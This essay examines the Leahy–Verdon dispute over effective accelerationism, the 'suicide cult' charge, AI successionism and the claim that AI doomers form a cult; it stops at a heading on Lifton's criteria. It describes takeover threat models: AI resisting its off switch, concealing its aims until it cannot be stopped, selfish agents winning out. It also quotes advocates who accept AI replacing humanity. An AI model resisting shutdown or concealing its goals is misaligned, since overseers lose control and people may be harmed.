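# Connor Leahy's "suicide cult" charge against effective accelerationism and the e/acc response

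## Connor Leahy, Guillaume Verdon and the dispute over speeding up AI

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters want technology, especially artificial intelligence, to develop as fast as possible with little or no regulation. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and entrepreneur, co-founded it under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Connor Leahy, a German-American AI researcher, campaigns for the opposite policy. He has called e/acc a suicide cult because he says it embraces the replacement or death of humanity. Verdon and his allies answer that the real cult is the "doomers", their name for people who think advanced AI may well kill everyone. Leahy and Verdon debated on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in early 2024.

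Leahy and Verdon both accept that AI can become very powerful. They disagree about what happens after AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches people across almost all intellectual work), and especially about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost everything.

### Leahy and the case for a ban

In 2019, while still a student, Leahy built a system in his dormitory room to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-2, which OpenAI was then withholding. In a 2026 podcast interview, Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he recalled that GPT-2 could barely string a few sentences together, but it shocked him because nobody had designed it for a particular task. Its makers fed it text, and it learned more patterns as they gave it more text and computing power. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black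 and Leo Gao, a grassroots group that set out to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. Its GPT-J, released in June 2021, was then the largest open-source model of the GPT-3 type. This early work contrasts with his current support for a ban on superintelligence, since e/acc's supporters also favor the free circulation of models.

In March 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture, a company that worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. A year later he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling on all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining the nonprofit ControlAI as its US Director. ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, and says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their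 staff since mid-2025.

Leahy's reasons for thinking that uncontrolled superintelligence would end in extinction come down to four steps:

1. Engineers grow modern AI rather than write it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and nobody can read off from the numbers why the system behaves as it does. Leahy points to chatbots that have encouraged children to kill themselves. No engineer wanted that, and the companies, he says, do not know how to stop it.
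2. A superintelligence would be software, so there would soon be millions or billions of copies. They would beat people at trading, engineering, weapons design, military planning and political persuasion.
3. Since nobody knows how to give such systems a reliable concern for human beings, they would pursue other ends, and people would lose wherever the two conflicted.
4. By then it would be too late to correct the mistake.

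Newcomers often reply that people could switch a dangerous machine off. Leahy's older answer, from the podcast Clearer Thinking, begins with a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible. It breaks through the wall and runs over the cats on its way to the coffee machine. The standard form of the argument adds that such a robot, even without malice, has a reason to resist its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off.

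The argument supports loss of control more strongly than it supports extinction. Extinction requires the further premise that machines with other aims would take the land and energy people live on, or remove people as an obstacle. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, offers something like this premise in NBC Chicago's *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate*. He argues that humans drove other species to extinction because human goals did not match theirs, and that "chimps are in zoos". The comparison is good evidence that the less intelligent party loses its say, but weaker evidence that it dies out, since the chimpanzees in zoos are alive. ControlAI words its claim with some care, saying that success in building superintelligence "would risk our extinction as a species".

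Leahy does not claim to know where the danger begins. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog towards a cliff, where the driver should stop or crawl. He borrows his legal line from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose definition covers autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the United States government. He concedes to Modern CTO that this definition is very broad, but argues that the size of the threat justifies it. He would not restrict narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which helps medical research. He would reconsider superintelligence after perhaps three generations of work by the best mathematicians and philosophers.

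### Verdon and the start of e/acc

Verdon studied mathematics and physics at McGill University and quantum information at the University of Waterloo, then worked on machine learning for quantum computers at Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2022 he co-founded Extropic, which designs AI chips whose basic units are probabilistic rather than fixed at 0 or 1 like those of an ordinary chip.

Verdon traces e/acc to despair as much as to theory. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online audio conversation, he describes a "nihilistic rabbit hole" in which physicists can conclude that nothing matters because the universe may end in heat death. Thinking about the forces that produced life and intelligence pulled him out. He had also watched talented friends become depressed about AI, and had heard of some who took their own lives. In a second transcript,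 diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), he says the harm done by this "doomer mind virus" was one of his reasons for starting the movement. He offers anecdotes rather than figures, but they explain why e/acc presented itself from the beginning as a cure for despair.

The movement grew out of late-night conversations on Twitter between Verdon and another pseudonymous user, Bayeslord. The Free Press dates its start to May 2022 and reports that the first conversations drew fewer than ten listeners; by the end of 2023, some drew 10,000. Four pseudonymous authors signed the newsletter that introduced e/acc that May. Verdon credits one of them, "Zesty", with the name, which combines accelerationism with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among the gravest dangers to humanity. Verdon recalls that EA was popular, so "we decided to troll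 them a bit". According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he has admitted that his announcement was something of a joke post.

Much of what e/acc promised was simple optimism. The founding newsletter declared that there was "nothing stopping us from creating abundance for every human alive" except the will to do it. In a conversation with Verdon and Bayeslord in early 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that the trouble since the 1970s has been stagnation, that growth makes politics less of a fight over shares, and that society should therefore push technology forward as hard as it can. He asked whether that was e/acc, and Verdon replied, "Nailed it." Andreessen's version didn't mention the cosmos, and a person could put "e/acc" in an online profile, as Andreessen later did, without believing anything unusual about physics.

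### The thermodynamic premise

Verdon himself holds a more ambitious view, which he and Bayeslord set out in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The notes are a list of short points that starts from the work of the American physicist Jeremy England.

England's subject is how lifelike order can arise in ordinary matter. The laws that govern molecules work as well backwards as forwards, yet eggs break and do not reassemble. Statistical physics ties the difference to heat. The more heat a change releases into its surroundings, the less likely it is that the surroundings will hand the heat back and undo the change, and the odds shrink exponentially. In 2013 England applied this to things that copy themselves, such as bacteria. Let g be the rate at which a replicator makes copies, and δ the rate at which a copy falls apart into its raw materials. For each act of copying he derived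 the inequality

total entropy produced ≥ ln(g/δ)

Entropy here measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements are open to a system. The total includes the entropy change inside the replicator and the heat it releases to its surroundings divided by the temperature, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If copies form a thousand times as fast as they fall apart, each copying must produce at least ln 1000, or about 6.9, such units. Anything that multiplies fast and also lasts must therefore dissipate energy. The inequality sets the minimum entropy production, and a real organism may produce more.

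England later developed a broader idea called "dissipative adaptation". When an outside source of energy keeps rearranging matter, the changes that absorb a lot of energy and release it as heat are the hardest to reverse. He argued that matter can therefore settle over time into shapes that look designed to absorb energy from that source.

From there, Verdon and Bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. They treat evolution as a special case, because good replicators consume more energy by multiplying, and intelligence as a quicker way of finding resources. In their account, companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for those resources. Capitalism steers resources to the useful ones, so they consider it a form of intelligence too, as did Nick Land, the philosopher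 behind an older and darker accelerationism, before them. They then turn this description into a goal for e/acc, which is to follow the "will of the universe", by which they mean a physical bias towards larger and smarter civilisations that extract energy on ever grander scales. In the same list, they disclaim any particular allegiance to biological minds, which is the basis of the charge that e/acc accepts human replacement.

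On this view, progress is measured by the energy a civilisation uses. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations this way in 1964. A type I civilisation commands the energy available on its planet, a type II that of its star, and a type III that of its galaxy. Verdon says e/acc's purpose is to climb this scale, and he sees AGI as the means.

### Why e/acc opposes regulation

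Verdon and Bayeslord also base their hostility to regulation on the same list, using an argument from biology. They cite a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which they state as saying that the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it, and they apply it to firms, products and cultures. In their view, a market tries many things at once and keeps what works, while a regulator slows improvement by narrowing the range of attempts. The regulator also works from crude models of a chaotic system and depends on a few people at the top who may be corrupt. Verdon's favourite example, in the conversation that diyhpl.us transcribed, is the Covid pandemic. China set one policy for everybody, while American states tried different ones and, he says, sooner found the best balance between calming worried people and protecting growth. He leaves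 deaths out of that balance, so the example is a weak test of how trial and error copes with a lethal risk.

Bayeslord had a more political worry. He took Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might make civilisation collapse by default, to recommend a world government with total surveillance and predictive policing. That overstates Bostrom's position, because he described what it would take to make such a world safe but did not urge anyone to put those measures in place. Still, Bayeslord's fear was sincere, and it accounts for the contempt in "decel", e/acc's word for anyone who wants to slow technology down. Verdon describes wanting to slow things down as the same as wanting to control them.

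The founders do not oppose safety work itself. The New Atlantis reports that Bayeslord called "reliability engineering" valuable and complained of people who claimed the founders were against safety work. They reject central control justified by predictions of catastrophe. Verdon grants that more variance means "more potential for downside", but relies on the system to learn from its failures. Selection can produce that learning only if something survives the failure and can try again, and Leahy thinks nothing would survive a failure with superintelligence.

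### How the two came to debate

Until late 2023 this was mostly an argument among people who already knew one another online. It reached a wider audience after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November. By the following Tuesday he was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were set to leave. The Free Press described the events as a battle between effective altruism (EA) and e/acc, noting that two of the board members behind the dismissal supported EA. There is less evidence that Altman's side was e/acc. He did not call himself e/acc, and the report that nearly all of the 770 employees who threatened to resign shared the e/acc outlook rests on one unnamed source. The board's stated reason for the dismissal was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Still, the framing lasted, and within weeks the US Secretary of Commerce,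 Gina Raimondo, told a defence forum that "effective acceleration" was too dangerous an approach to AI.

On 1 December 2023 Forbes revealed that Verdon was Beff Jezos. It had commissioned a voice comparison by a forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver, and said the disclosure was in the public interest. Many people condemned it, including some who thought his ideas were catastrophic. Verdon accepted the loss of his anonymity almost immediately. He called it "a new beginning for e/acc" in a post quoted by NBC Chicago, and said he could now use his credentials to speak for the movement beyond social media. He also announced $14.1 million in funding for Extropic that month.

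Once Verdon was publicly identified, invitations to debate came quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered to debate him, but Verdon refused and accused Patel of profiting from dubious cryptocurrencies. Patel then proposed a live broadcast with no moderator, to address any concern about fairness, and Verdon declined again. He had earlier withdrawn from a debate with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. When Verdon announced in December that he would debate Leahy instead, there was some doubt that he would, though a prediction market put the chance at 83 per cent. The debate did take place, as *on the debate between jezos and leahy* confirms.

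## The charge that e/acc accepts human replacement, and the direct replies

### What Leahy said

The phrase "suicide cult" has no known dated source among Leahy's public statements, so it works better as a label for his charge than as a quotation. Lavoipierre (2024), in *The AI insiders who want the controversial technology to be developed faster*, a report for Australia's ABC News, quotes Leahy telling Verdon in their debate that he knew no polite way to put it, "but Beff is evil". Lavoipierre also writes, without quoting Leahy, that the most serious charge against e/acc's supporters is that "they don't care if AI replaces the human species".

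Leahy also spoke about e/acc and Verdon for just over two minutes in footage from the day of the debate. The podcast released the footage that April as MLST's *Connor Leahy* (2024). The conversation then turned to entropy, life and morality, and touched on Hume's guillotine, the principle that facts alone cannot establish what anyone ought to do. The principle bears directly on e/acc because its founders derive a goal from a supposed tendency of the universe.

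The charge can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. e/acc values intelligence whatever its substrate, the physical material in which a mind runs.
2. A race to AGI without control would probably displace human beings.
3. Whoever knowingly promotes such a race accepts human death.

The charge that e/acc accepts human replacement straightforwardly fits only the last of the three camps Lavoipierre describes within the movement. Some supporters think advanced AI will be unwilling or unable to harm people, so they reject the second premise. Others think it might do harm but that the reward is worth the risk, so they accept only a chance of death. The third camp sees AI as the next stage of evolution and believes humans should make way for it even if it replaces them.

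### Indifference to substrate

Verdon and Bayeslord grant the first premise in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They disclaim any special allegiance to biology and write that parts of the movement, including Verdon, are "post-humanists". They argue that consciousness will have to be "transduced to non-biological substrates" to reach the stars, where most free energy lies, and they recommend working directly on the technology for this. They also compare attachment to the human form with geocentrism and expect future generations to view both in much the same way.

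None of this commits them to accepting anyone's death. A person can believe that a mind in silicon matters as much as a mind in brain tissue and still think that destroying either is murder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of e/acc's best-known critics, has long warned that AI will probably kill everyone. Yet according to *unpicking extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he has made clear that his view does not depend on preserving biological humans. If indifference to substrate were enough to support the charge, it would apply to him too.

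The problem is that the notes don't commit e/acc to preserving humans in particular. Verdon and Bayeslord want to maintain "the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence itself", which could outlast everyone now alive. Lavoipierre quotes Verdon in similar terms, on a "beautiful state of matter" that people have a responsibility to scale up because "the options are to grow or die". *unpicking extinction* interprets e/acc as having no bias in favour of humans as goods in themselves, wanting as much intelligence in the cosmos as possible, and tolerating whatever that intelligence goes on to produce. That interpretation seems fair to the notes. An e/acc supporter may well object to replacing today's people with a larger number of other minds, but would have to base that objection on moral views not found in the notes.

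The founders' evolutionary argument offers humans little reassurance. They write that our own civilisation would never have emerged if every ancestral species had feared "evolutionary forks from itself". After a fork, the older branch can in principle survive alongside the new one, but the ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees is gone, and so is *Homo erectus*.

### Alignment by default

The most substantial reply disputes the second premise. Verdon's defenders say critics overlook his faith in markets. On this view, an AI that harms its users will lose them, its maker will lose revenue, and investors will move their money to a rival with a safer product. Over time, the surviving systems will be the ones people want. Extinction would be the worst business outcome because it would leave no customers. This is alignment by default, the belief that advanced AI will turn out friendly without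 special effort. Someone who sincerely believes this may be badly wrong, but they are not knowingly promoting human death.

The notes come close to stating this view. Verdon and Bayeslord say that letting the free market find uses for a new technology is much better than "fear-mongering", and they describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". They don't explain why that process would keep serving humans.

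The market argument works only if people notice the harm while they can still buy from someone else, and only if they remain the ones with the money. It works tolerably for a faulty chatbot but much less well for a system that conceals its aims until nobody can stop it. The second condition is also hard to reconcile with e/acc's own account of the economy. According to the notes, resources flow to whatever is useful to civilisation as a whole, and higher forms of intelligence "will be naturally statistically favored". If firms run by AI came to do most of the buying and selling, the market would reward whatever those firms wanted.

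Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, like Verdon, expects natural selection to operate on AI, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. *unpicking extinction* summarises his argument that competition produces many varieties of AI agent and that selection may favour the selfish ones. Kinship, cooperation and moral norms have restrained selfishness among humans and some animals, but nothing guarantees that they would restrain software. The post adds an objection on e/acc's own terms, which is that AI systems that fought one another might waste energy indefinitely instead of using it to build a grander civilisation. This is speculative, since AIs might also cooperate better than people do.

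Optimists usually point to the record, in which technology has on the whole been good for people. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) draws on conversations with accelerationists and sorts them into "naive optimists" and "honest extinctionists", who expect humans to be replaced. The extinctionists, like the doomers, thought that humans had benefited from technology because they had a monopoly on intelligence, which AGI would end. The optimists often seemed uninterested in whether their own view was true. These are one writer's impressions, but the argument about monopoly doesn't depend on them. Technology's record of helping humans while they were the most intelligent species is little evidence that they would benefit from a technology more intelligent than they are.

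### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

Before Verdon debated Leahy, Yudkowsky doubted that he and Verdon would have much to debate. They did not seem to disagree about which actions lead to which outcomes, and Yudkowsky thought Verdon simply approved of the outcome. A commenter on *unpicking extinction* quotes Yudkowsky's view that Verdon does not care enough about the prediction of extinction to dispute it and is "happy so long as entropy increases faster than it otherwise would". If Yudkowsky is right, Verdon concedes the second premise and the disagreement is entirely about values.

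The commenter quotes the model only to reject it, and argues that entropy plays the role in e/acc that money plays in Ayn Rand's philosophy, as a sign of being on the right track rather than the good itself. This is probably half right, because the notes describe turning energy into "utility" as well as into entropy.

The two sides also disagree about what would replace humans. Yudkowsky predicts that the superintelligence that wipes people out "will not want other happy minds around, or even to become happy itself". Verdon and Bayeslord see "no need to worry" about "zombie" intelligence, meaning intelligence with no inner experience, because they expect it to be outcompeted by conscious intelligence. They treat consciousness as something that appears once a mind is large and complex enough. Nick Bostrom took the opposite possibility seriously in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he imagined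 a technologically advanced society that contains nobody whose welfare matters. If a race to AGI produces such a society, e/acc fails by its own standard. The founders dismiss this danger in one sentence of their notes, without evidence.

Yudkowsky once described the position he would accept as a real disagreement about outcomes. Someone who held it would predict that AIs of almost any design will care about other sentient minds for their own sake, and would promise to back off if shown to be wrong. The notes don't contain this prediction or a promise to back off.

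### Would more consciousness be better?

Verdon's defenders also deny that promoting AI means accepting death. They say that he values consciousness and that a world with less of it would be worse, so extinction cannot be his goal. This argument rules out an empty universe, but not the replacement of humans by conscious machines. Suppose the energy that supports one human could run ten conscious machines. If only the number of minds matters, replacing the human is a tenfold gain, and keeping both is best only as long as people use nothing that the machines could use better. To avoid that conclusion, e/acc would need to hold that new minds cannot make up for the loss of existing people.

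In the debate, Verdon told Leahy, "I'm not trying to actually replace humans." There is no good reason to doubt that he meant it, but many harms are unintended, and Lavoipierre remarked that Verdon did not sound very committed to preventing replacement either.

A further reply concerns the meaning of "posthuman". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) separates transhumanists, who want to keep some version of humanity going through life extension, enhancement and eventually uploading (copying a mind from a brain into a computer), from posthumanists, who want descendants that move beyond humanity. Verdon rejects a transhumanism tied to "the human form", so a person who lived on as an upload might be posthuman by his definition and transhuman by Vox's. Some of the hostility towards him may come from confusing the two definitions. But the founders have also promised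 to create "unthinkable next-generation lifeforms" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Effective accelerationism*), which sound like new beings rather than existing people in new bodies. The posthumanist passages are compatible with uploading but don't commit e/acc to it.

### How many supporters want this?

In *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is confident that Verdon would be content with a future in which AI replaces people, but he does not think the same of the movement. Citing surveys, he estimates that "perhaps roughly 15%" of those willing to wear the e/acc label on Twitter endorse that position. He gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question, so the figure can support little more than the claim that most supporters disagree with the view he ascribes to their founder. A self-chosen online label is also a poor basis for sampling, because some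 people adopt it when they simply like the joke or dislike regulators.

Some evidence suggests other motives. Haodong Mo, an Australian software engineer whom Lavoipierre interviewed, argued that thousands of people die every day from disease, war and shortage, and that each day of delay in building an AI able to solve these problems means more deaths. This argument for speed makes sense only if humans survive to benefit. Mo shared many of e/acc's goals but refused the label, and had left its main chat rooms because of the bigotry there. A commenter on *what is up with e acc* expects any serious e/acc constituency to come from people who fear an AI that serves the current power structure more than one that nobody has deliberately aligned. In 2026 a commenter on *the slow death of the accelerationist* wondered whether the movement had ever been more than a demand for an unregulated technology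 sector.

This reply defends e/acc's supporters better than it defends the doctrine. If 85 per cent of them reject replacement, it is unfair to say that they want to die, but critics can still reasonably ask whether the policy they support would kill them.

### Four futures

Hypothetical futures in which the surviving AI is conscious and keeps expanding, as Verdon and Bayeslord expect, show how far the e/acc texts go in accepting human replacement.

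| Future | Where the e/acc texts stand | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and carries on | Allowed, not endorsed | Verdon denies wanting it, but the notes give no value to existing people that would rule it out |
| People upload by choice | Endorsed | The notes call for moving consciousness to non-biological substrates |
| People live on under dominant AI | Left open | The notes favour higher intelligence but oppose top-down control |
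| Humans die out from another cause and AI survives | Endorsed as better than nothing | The notes aim to preserve intelligence, in whatever form |

Verdon and Bayeslord's case against central planning gives humans some protection from a single AI that ruled everything, because it would be the kind of central controller they distrust. But it gives humans no protection from an economy of thousands of competing AIs that together leave people with no say, because Verdon and Bayeslord have no similar objection to that.

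If AI killed everyone in one future and an asteroid did in another, and machines flourished afterward in both, people who rank futures only by how much intelligence they contain would have to rank the two equally once everyone was dead. Hardly anyone else would. The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the fact of being extinct, and *unpicking extinction* builds on this to argue that the timing and manner of our end matter, as well as what we leave behind. One of its commenters had trouble imagining "anyone who would murder me as a worthy successor". Someone can be glad that something would survive us and still regard its killing us as a crime.

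The post also makes an argument for delay that does not depend on humans being special. Extinction is irreversible, so if people are unsure what should eventually succeed them, waiting keeps every option open, including the one e/acc prefers.

### Whether "suicide" is the right word

If an uncontrolled AI killed everyone, nearly all the dead would be people who had never heard of e/acc, and many would be children. The right comparison for their deaths is homicide, or reckless endangerment if the developers sincerely believed their machines were safe. The phrase "suicide cult", which Leahy supposedly used, is too harsh on e/acc supporters, most of whom do not intend to die, and it understates what would happen to everyone else.

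Humanity has not chosen to destroy itself, so "suicide" is hard to defend even as a metaphor that treats humanity as a single agent. Leahy's whole case for a ban is that a few companies are deciding for everyone else. Of the four futures, only uploading by choice requires consent, and whether a person survives uploading is an open philosophical question.

e/acc's supporters, for their part, think that their opponents are the ones who are choosing death. The journalist Io Dodds sums up their pitch as a fight against people who would condemn the species to "slow death by stagnation", and their motto is "accelerate or die". This helps to explain why the charge bounces off them. It would be a reasonable answer if the choice lay between speed and permanent stagnation, but a ban on superintelligence leaves most technology alone.

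### AI successionism since the debate

The view that Leahy's charge describes now has open advocates. Called AI successionism, it holds that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place. In September 2025, Vox's reporter attended an invitation-only symposium on the "Worthy Successor" at the New York Academy of Sciences. Its organiser, the market researcher Dan Faggella, described consciousness as a flame and humanity as a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Successionists of this kind think it is wrong even to align AI with human values. Afterwards, a biologist said that only a select group of people would make it through a merger with machines. A researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive, because AI has learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense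 live on.

Vox says e/acc has amplified this vision and describes Verdon as willing to speed up AI "even at the expense of humanity", which goes further than his own wording. Faggella's project also differs from e/acc. He asks what would make a successor worthy, which implies that some would not be. Verdon and Bayeslord leave the choice to selection, which is more careless on that point.

Successionism also has supporters whose views did not come from e/acc. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* counts Google co-founder Larry Page among them, and Page was already accusing Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* discusses a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, who calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics". Price interviewed Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025.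 Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reprints a passage in which Sutton compares AIs to children and says no parent would want to control a child with an off button. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA".

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for successionism. People who build AI want to be heroes on the right side of history, and they find it hard to live with the thought that their work may end in disaster. Successionism resolves the conflict by treating the disaster as a success. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that successionists are wrong, and the same discomfort could just as easily produce the more common excuse that it is better for the good guys to build AI first.

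Vox says the movement is not fringe, while the commenter on *what is up with e acc* calls successionists "a relatively small, fairly wacky group". Both could be true, since the guest list, which included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, is evidence of access rather than of numbers. The writer Jasmine Sun said in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that access may matter more, because so few people can build the most advanced AI that their private beliefs could shape decisions for everyone. She found it troubling that prominent people could not even agree that humans should stay in control.

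Verdon was still arguing about control in 2026, when he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin defends "d/acc", which also favors accelerating technology, but more carefully, to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. The debate, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, began with thermodynamics and spent almost twenty minutes on autonomous agents and artificial life.

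## The counter-charge that AI doomers are the cult

### Who made the accusation

Verdon and his allies were calling their opponents a cult before he debated Leahy, and Verdon still does. In June 2023, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) called concern about AI risk a cult and likened it to older movements that expected the world to end soon. That November, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Verdon wrote of the doomers, "This was always their plan", and continued, "Infiltrate. Subvert" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). That post describes a conspiracy more than a cult.

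On 2 December 2023, Mike Solana, who runs the technology publication Pirate Wires, published an article attacking Forbes for revealing Verdon's name. He wrote that e/acc was "not a cult (as Effective Altruism, for example, increasingly appears to be)" and that it was hardly even a movement, only a funny meme in favour of technology. Dodds reported in early 2024, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, that Verdon had repeatedly called effective altruism a "death cult".

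Verdon's present version of the counter-charge dates from July 2026, when the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him on the podcast Manifold (*Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*). Verdon called doomerism a "hyperstitious mind virus" and a kind of collective hallucination. He also imagined the heads of AI laboratories deciding to "instrumentally use this cult" to recruit very clever people, but he thinks most of the recruits mean well.

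The accusation covers several groups that only partly overlap. Effective altruists also pay for malaria nets. The rationalists, a community founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, set out to improve how people reason, and many of them came to fear AI. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to critics who treat such groups as one ideology, Ozy Brennan argues that their members often accept one belief and reject another. Many people who fear AI belong to none of these groups. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for research that underlies modern AI, became worried after long academic careers. Dodds cites a poll in which 75 per cent of Americans were concerned about existential risk, far more people than belong to these groups.

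### A prophecy nobody can test in time

Andreessen asked what the doomers' testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. These are fair questions, but waiting will not answer them. Nobody would be left to check a forecast of extinction if it came true, and survival would be only weak evidence against it. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), an essay critical of the rationalists, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. If a sceptic put the chance at one in a hundred, the sceptic would be giving survival a 99 per cent chance and Hubinger at most 90 per cent. A decade of survival would therefore favour the sceptic by only about 1.1 to 1.

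The better reply is to test the steps that lead to the prediction. Leahy's argument depends on companies being unable to reliably control what their systems do, and researchers can check that on existing systems. Hinton, Bengio and others proposed something similar in a 2023 paper on managing AI risks. They wanted independent auditors to have access to AI laboratories and companies to adopt safety measures once a model showed dangerous capabilities. These proposals partly answer Andreessen's question about the danger zone.

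Verdon heard these proposals in a December 2023 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, published as *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He agreed that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He expected outside auditors to appear anyway, because customers would want proof that a product was reliable. He objected to a rule that a third of research funding go to safety, which he found arbitrary. This is an ordinary disagreement about regulation, and it's hard to see why one side of it should count as a cult.

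e/acc's main prediction has the same defect, since nobody can observe whether markets keep a superintelligence friendly until one exists. Brennan adds that people who worry about AI mostly expect it soon and consider the danger substantial. They haven't rearranged their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. Whether they are right is a question about machines, and their habits have little bearing on it.

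### Fear as an argument for central control

Verdon told Fridman that doomerism might be useful for "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. He feared that government and the leading firms would form an AI cartel with a monopoly on the technology. Hsu later put to him the argument that controlling AI requires a world government, because if everyone but Singapore stopped building AI, Singapore would win. That government would decide which AIs could exist, and the people running it could control everyone else. Verdon agreed, and added that concentrated power attracts people who want it for themselves. He considers Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a good person who might lose his company to someone worse. He dreads a single AI that understands people well enough to manufacture their consent, which would make democracy an illusion.

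This is a serious worry, and people who think superintelligence would be lethal have reason to share it. But a danger can be real even if it is useful to people who want power. The OpenAI affair was also not good evidence for Verdon's view of his opponents. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part in Altman's dismissal, and that the board was mainly concerned that Altman was centralising power in the company and shielding himself from oversight. This is a single anonymous account, but if it is right, the board shared Verdon's worry about centralised power.

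Fridman replied that slowing down and speeding up can each either concentrate power or spread it. He asked what would stop one company from getting far ahead of the others. Verdon answered that he didn't believe in a sudden takeoff and that open-source models could stay close behind the best private ones. His proposed protection against tyranny therefore also depends on a forecast about AI.

A ban like Leahy's would not give any company a monopoly on superintelligence, because nobody would be allowed to build it. Enforcing the ban is a harder problem. Brennan criticises Émile Torres, who also supports a moratorium, for not admitting that it would need some threat of military force. Yudkowsky does admit this, and supports a treaty that would permit strikes on countries that kept developing AI.

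Still, Verdon exaggerates when he tells Hsu that the authorities would have to police "every ounce of compute" and every person in a basement. He had explained to Fridman that the AI hardware supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia dominates the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Anyone who captured one of these links, he said, would more or less capture the field. This concentration is bad for free competition, but it would let inspectors focus on a small number of factories and large data centres. Verdon's company, Extropic, is trying to develop other ways to make AI hardware. If it succeeds, a ban would be harder to enforce.

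He has softened a little since 2023. In the Manifold interview he said he used to want no centralisation at all and now thinks some balance is needed. He might accept some AI regulation eventually but prefers none for now.

### Hyperstition

A hyperstition is a belief that helps make itself true as it spreads. The term comes from the circle around Nick Land in the 1990s. Verdon told Fridman that expecting either doom or a better future makes that outcome more likely, which is why he wanted to build "a movement of viral optimism". In 2026 he compared this effect to driving, where the car goes where the driver looks.

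His best evidence is the history of the AI companies. Doomers described a machine of almost unlimited power, and ambitious people decided to build it. Dodds recounts that OpenAI's founders hoped to make AGI benefit humanity by creating it first. John Greer, who also questioned Verdon in the Manifold interview, recalled that Altman had given Yudkowsky some credit, and said people in Berkeley now admitted that they had helped push the technology forward. If so, the warnings helped start the race. But this counts against people who respond to a dangerous technology by building it first, and Leahy wants nobody to build it.

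Verdon also argues that studying a danger can create it. Someone who explores the design of deadly viruses may let one escape, and a company that trains a model for cyberattacks may get a cyberweapon. That is a good reason for caution in such research, but a weaker reason to stop looking for dangers, because a model that is good at writing software may also be good at breaking into it, whether or not anyone has checked.

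He seems not to notice that his argument about hostility concedes much of what the doomers fear. He says today's AI systems have little or no interest in persisting, but if that changes, people who want to unplug them or bomb data centres will turn them into enemies and bring about the war between humans and machines that he hopes to avoid. This implies that a future AI might value its own survival and treat people with access to the off switch as a threat. If people are then too afraid to switch it off, they have already lost control of it.

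There is also a more literal mechanism, which works through training data. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about AIs that turn on people. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, warned in 2025 that such text might make models behave worse. The obvious remedy is to change the training data, and the public can keep discussing the risk.

Warnings often prevent what they describe. Chemists warned in the 1970s that certain gases would damage the ozone layer, and governments later agreed to phase them out. The idea of hyperstition doesn't help predict whether a warning will work like that or backfire. Verdon also applies the idea inconsistently. He told Hsu that people don't have the power to stop progress, but later in the same recording he told Greer that the world is far more steerable than most people think. If so, people could also steer it towards a pause.

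### Lifton's criteria, applied to both sides

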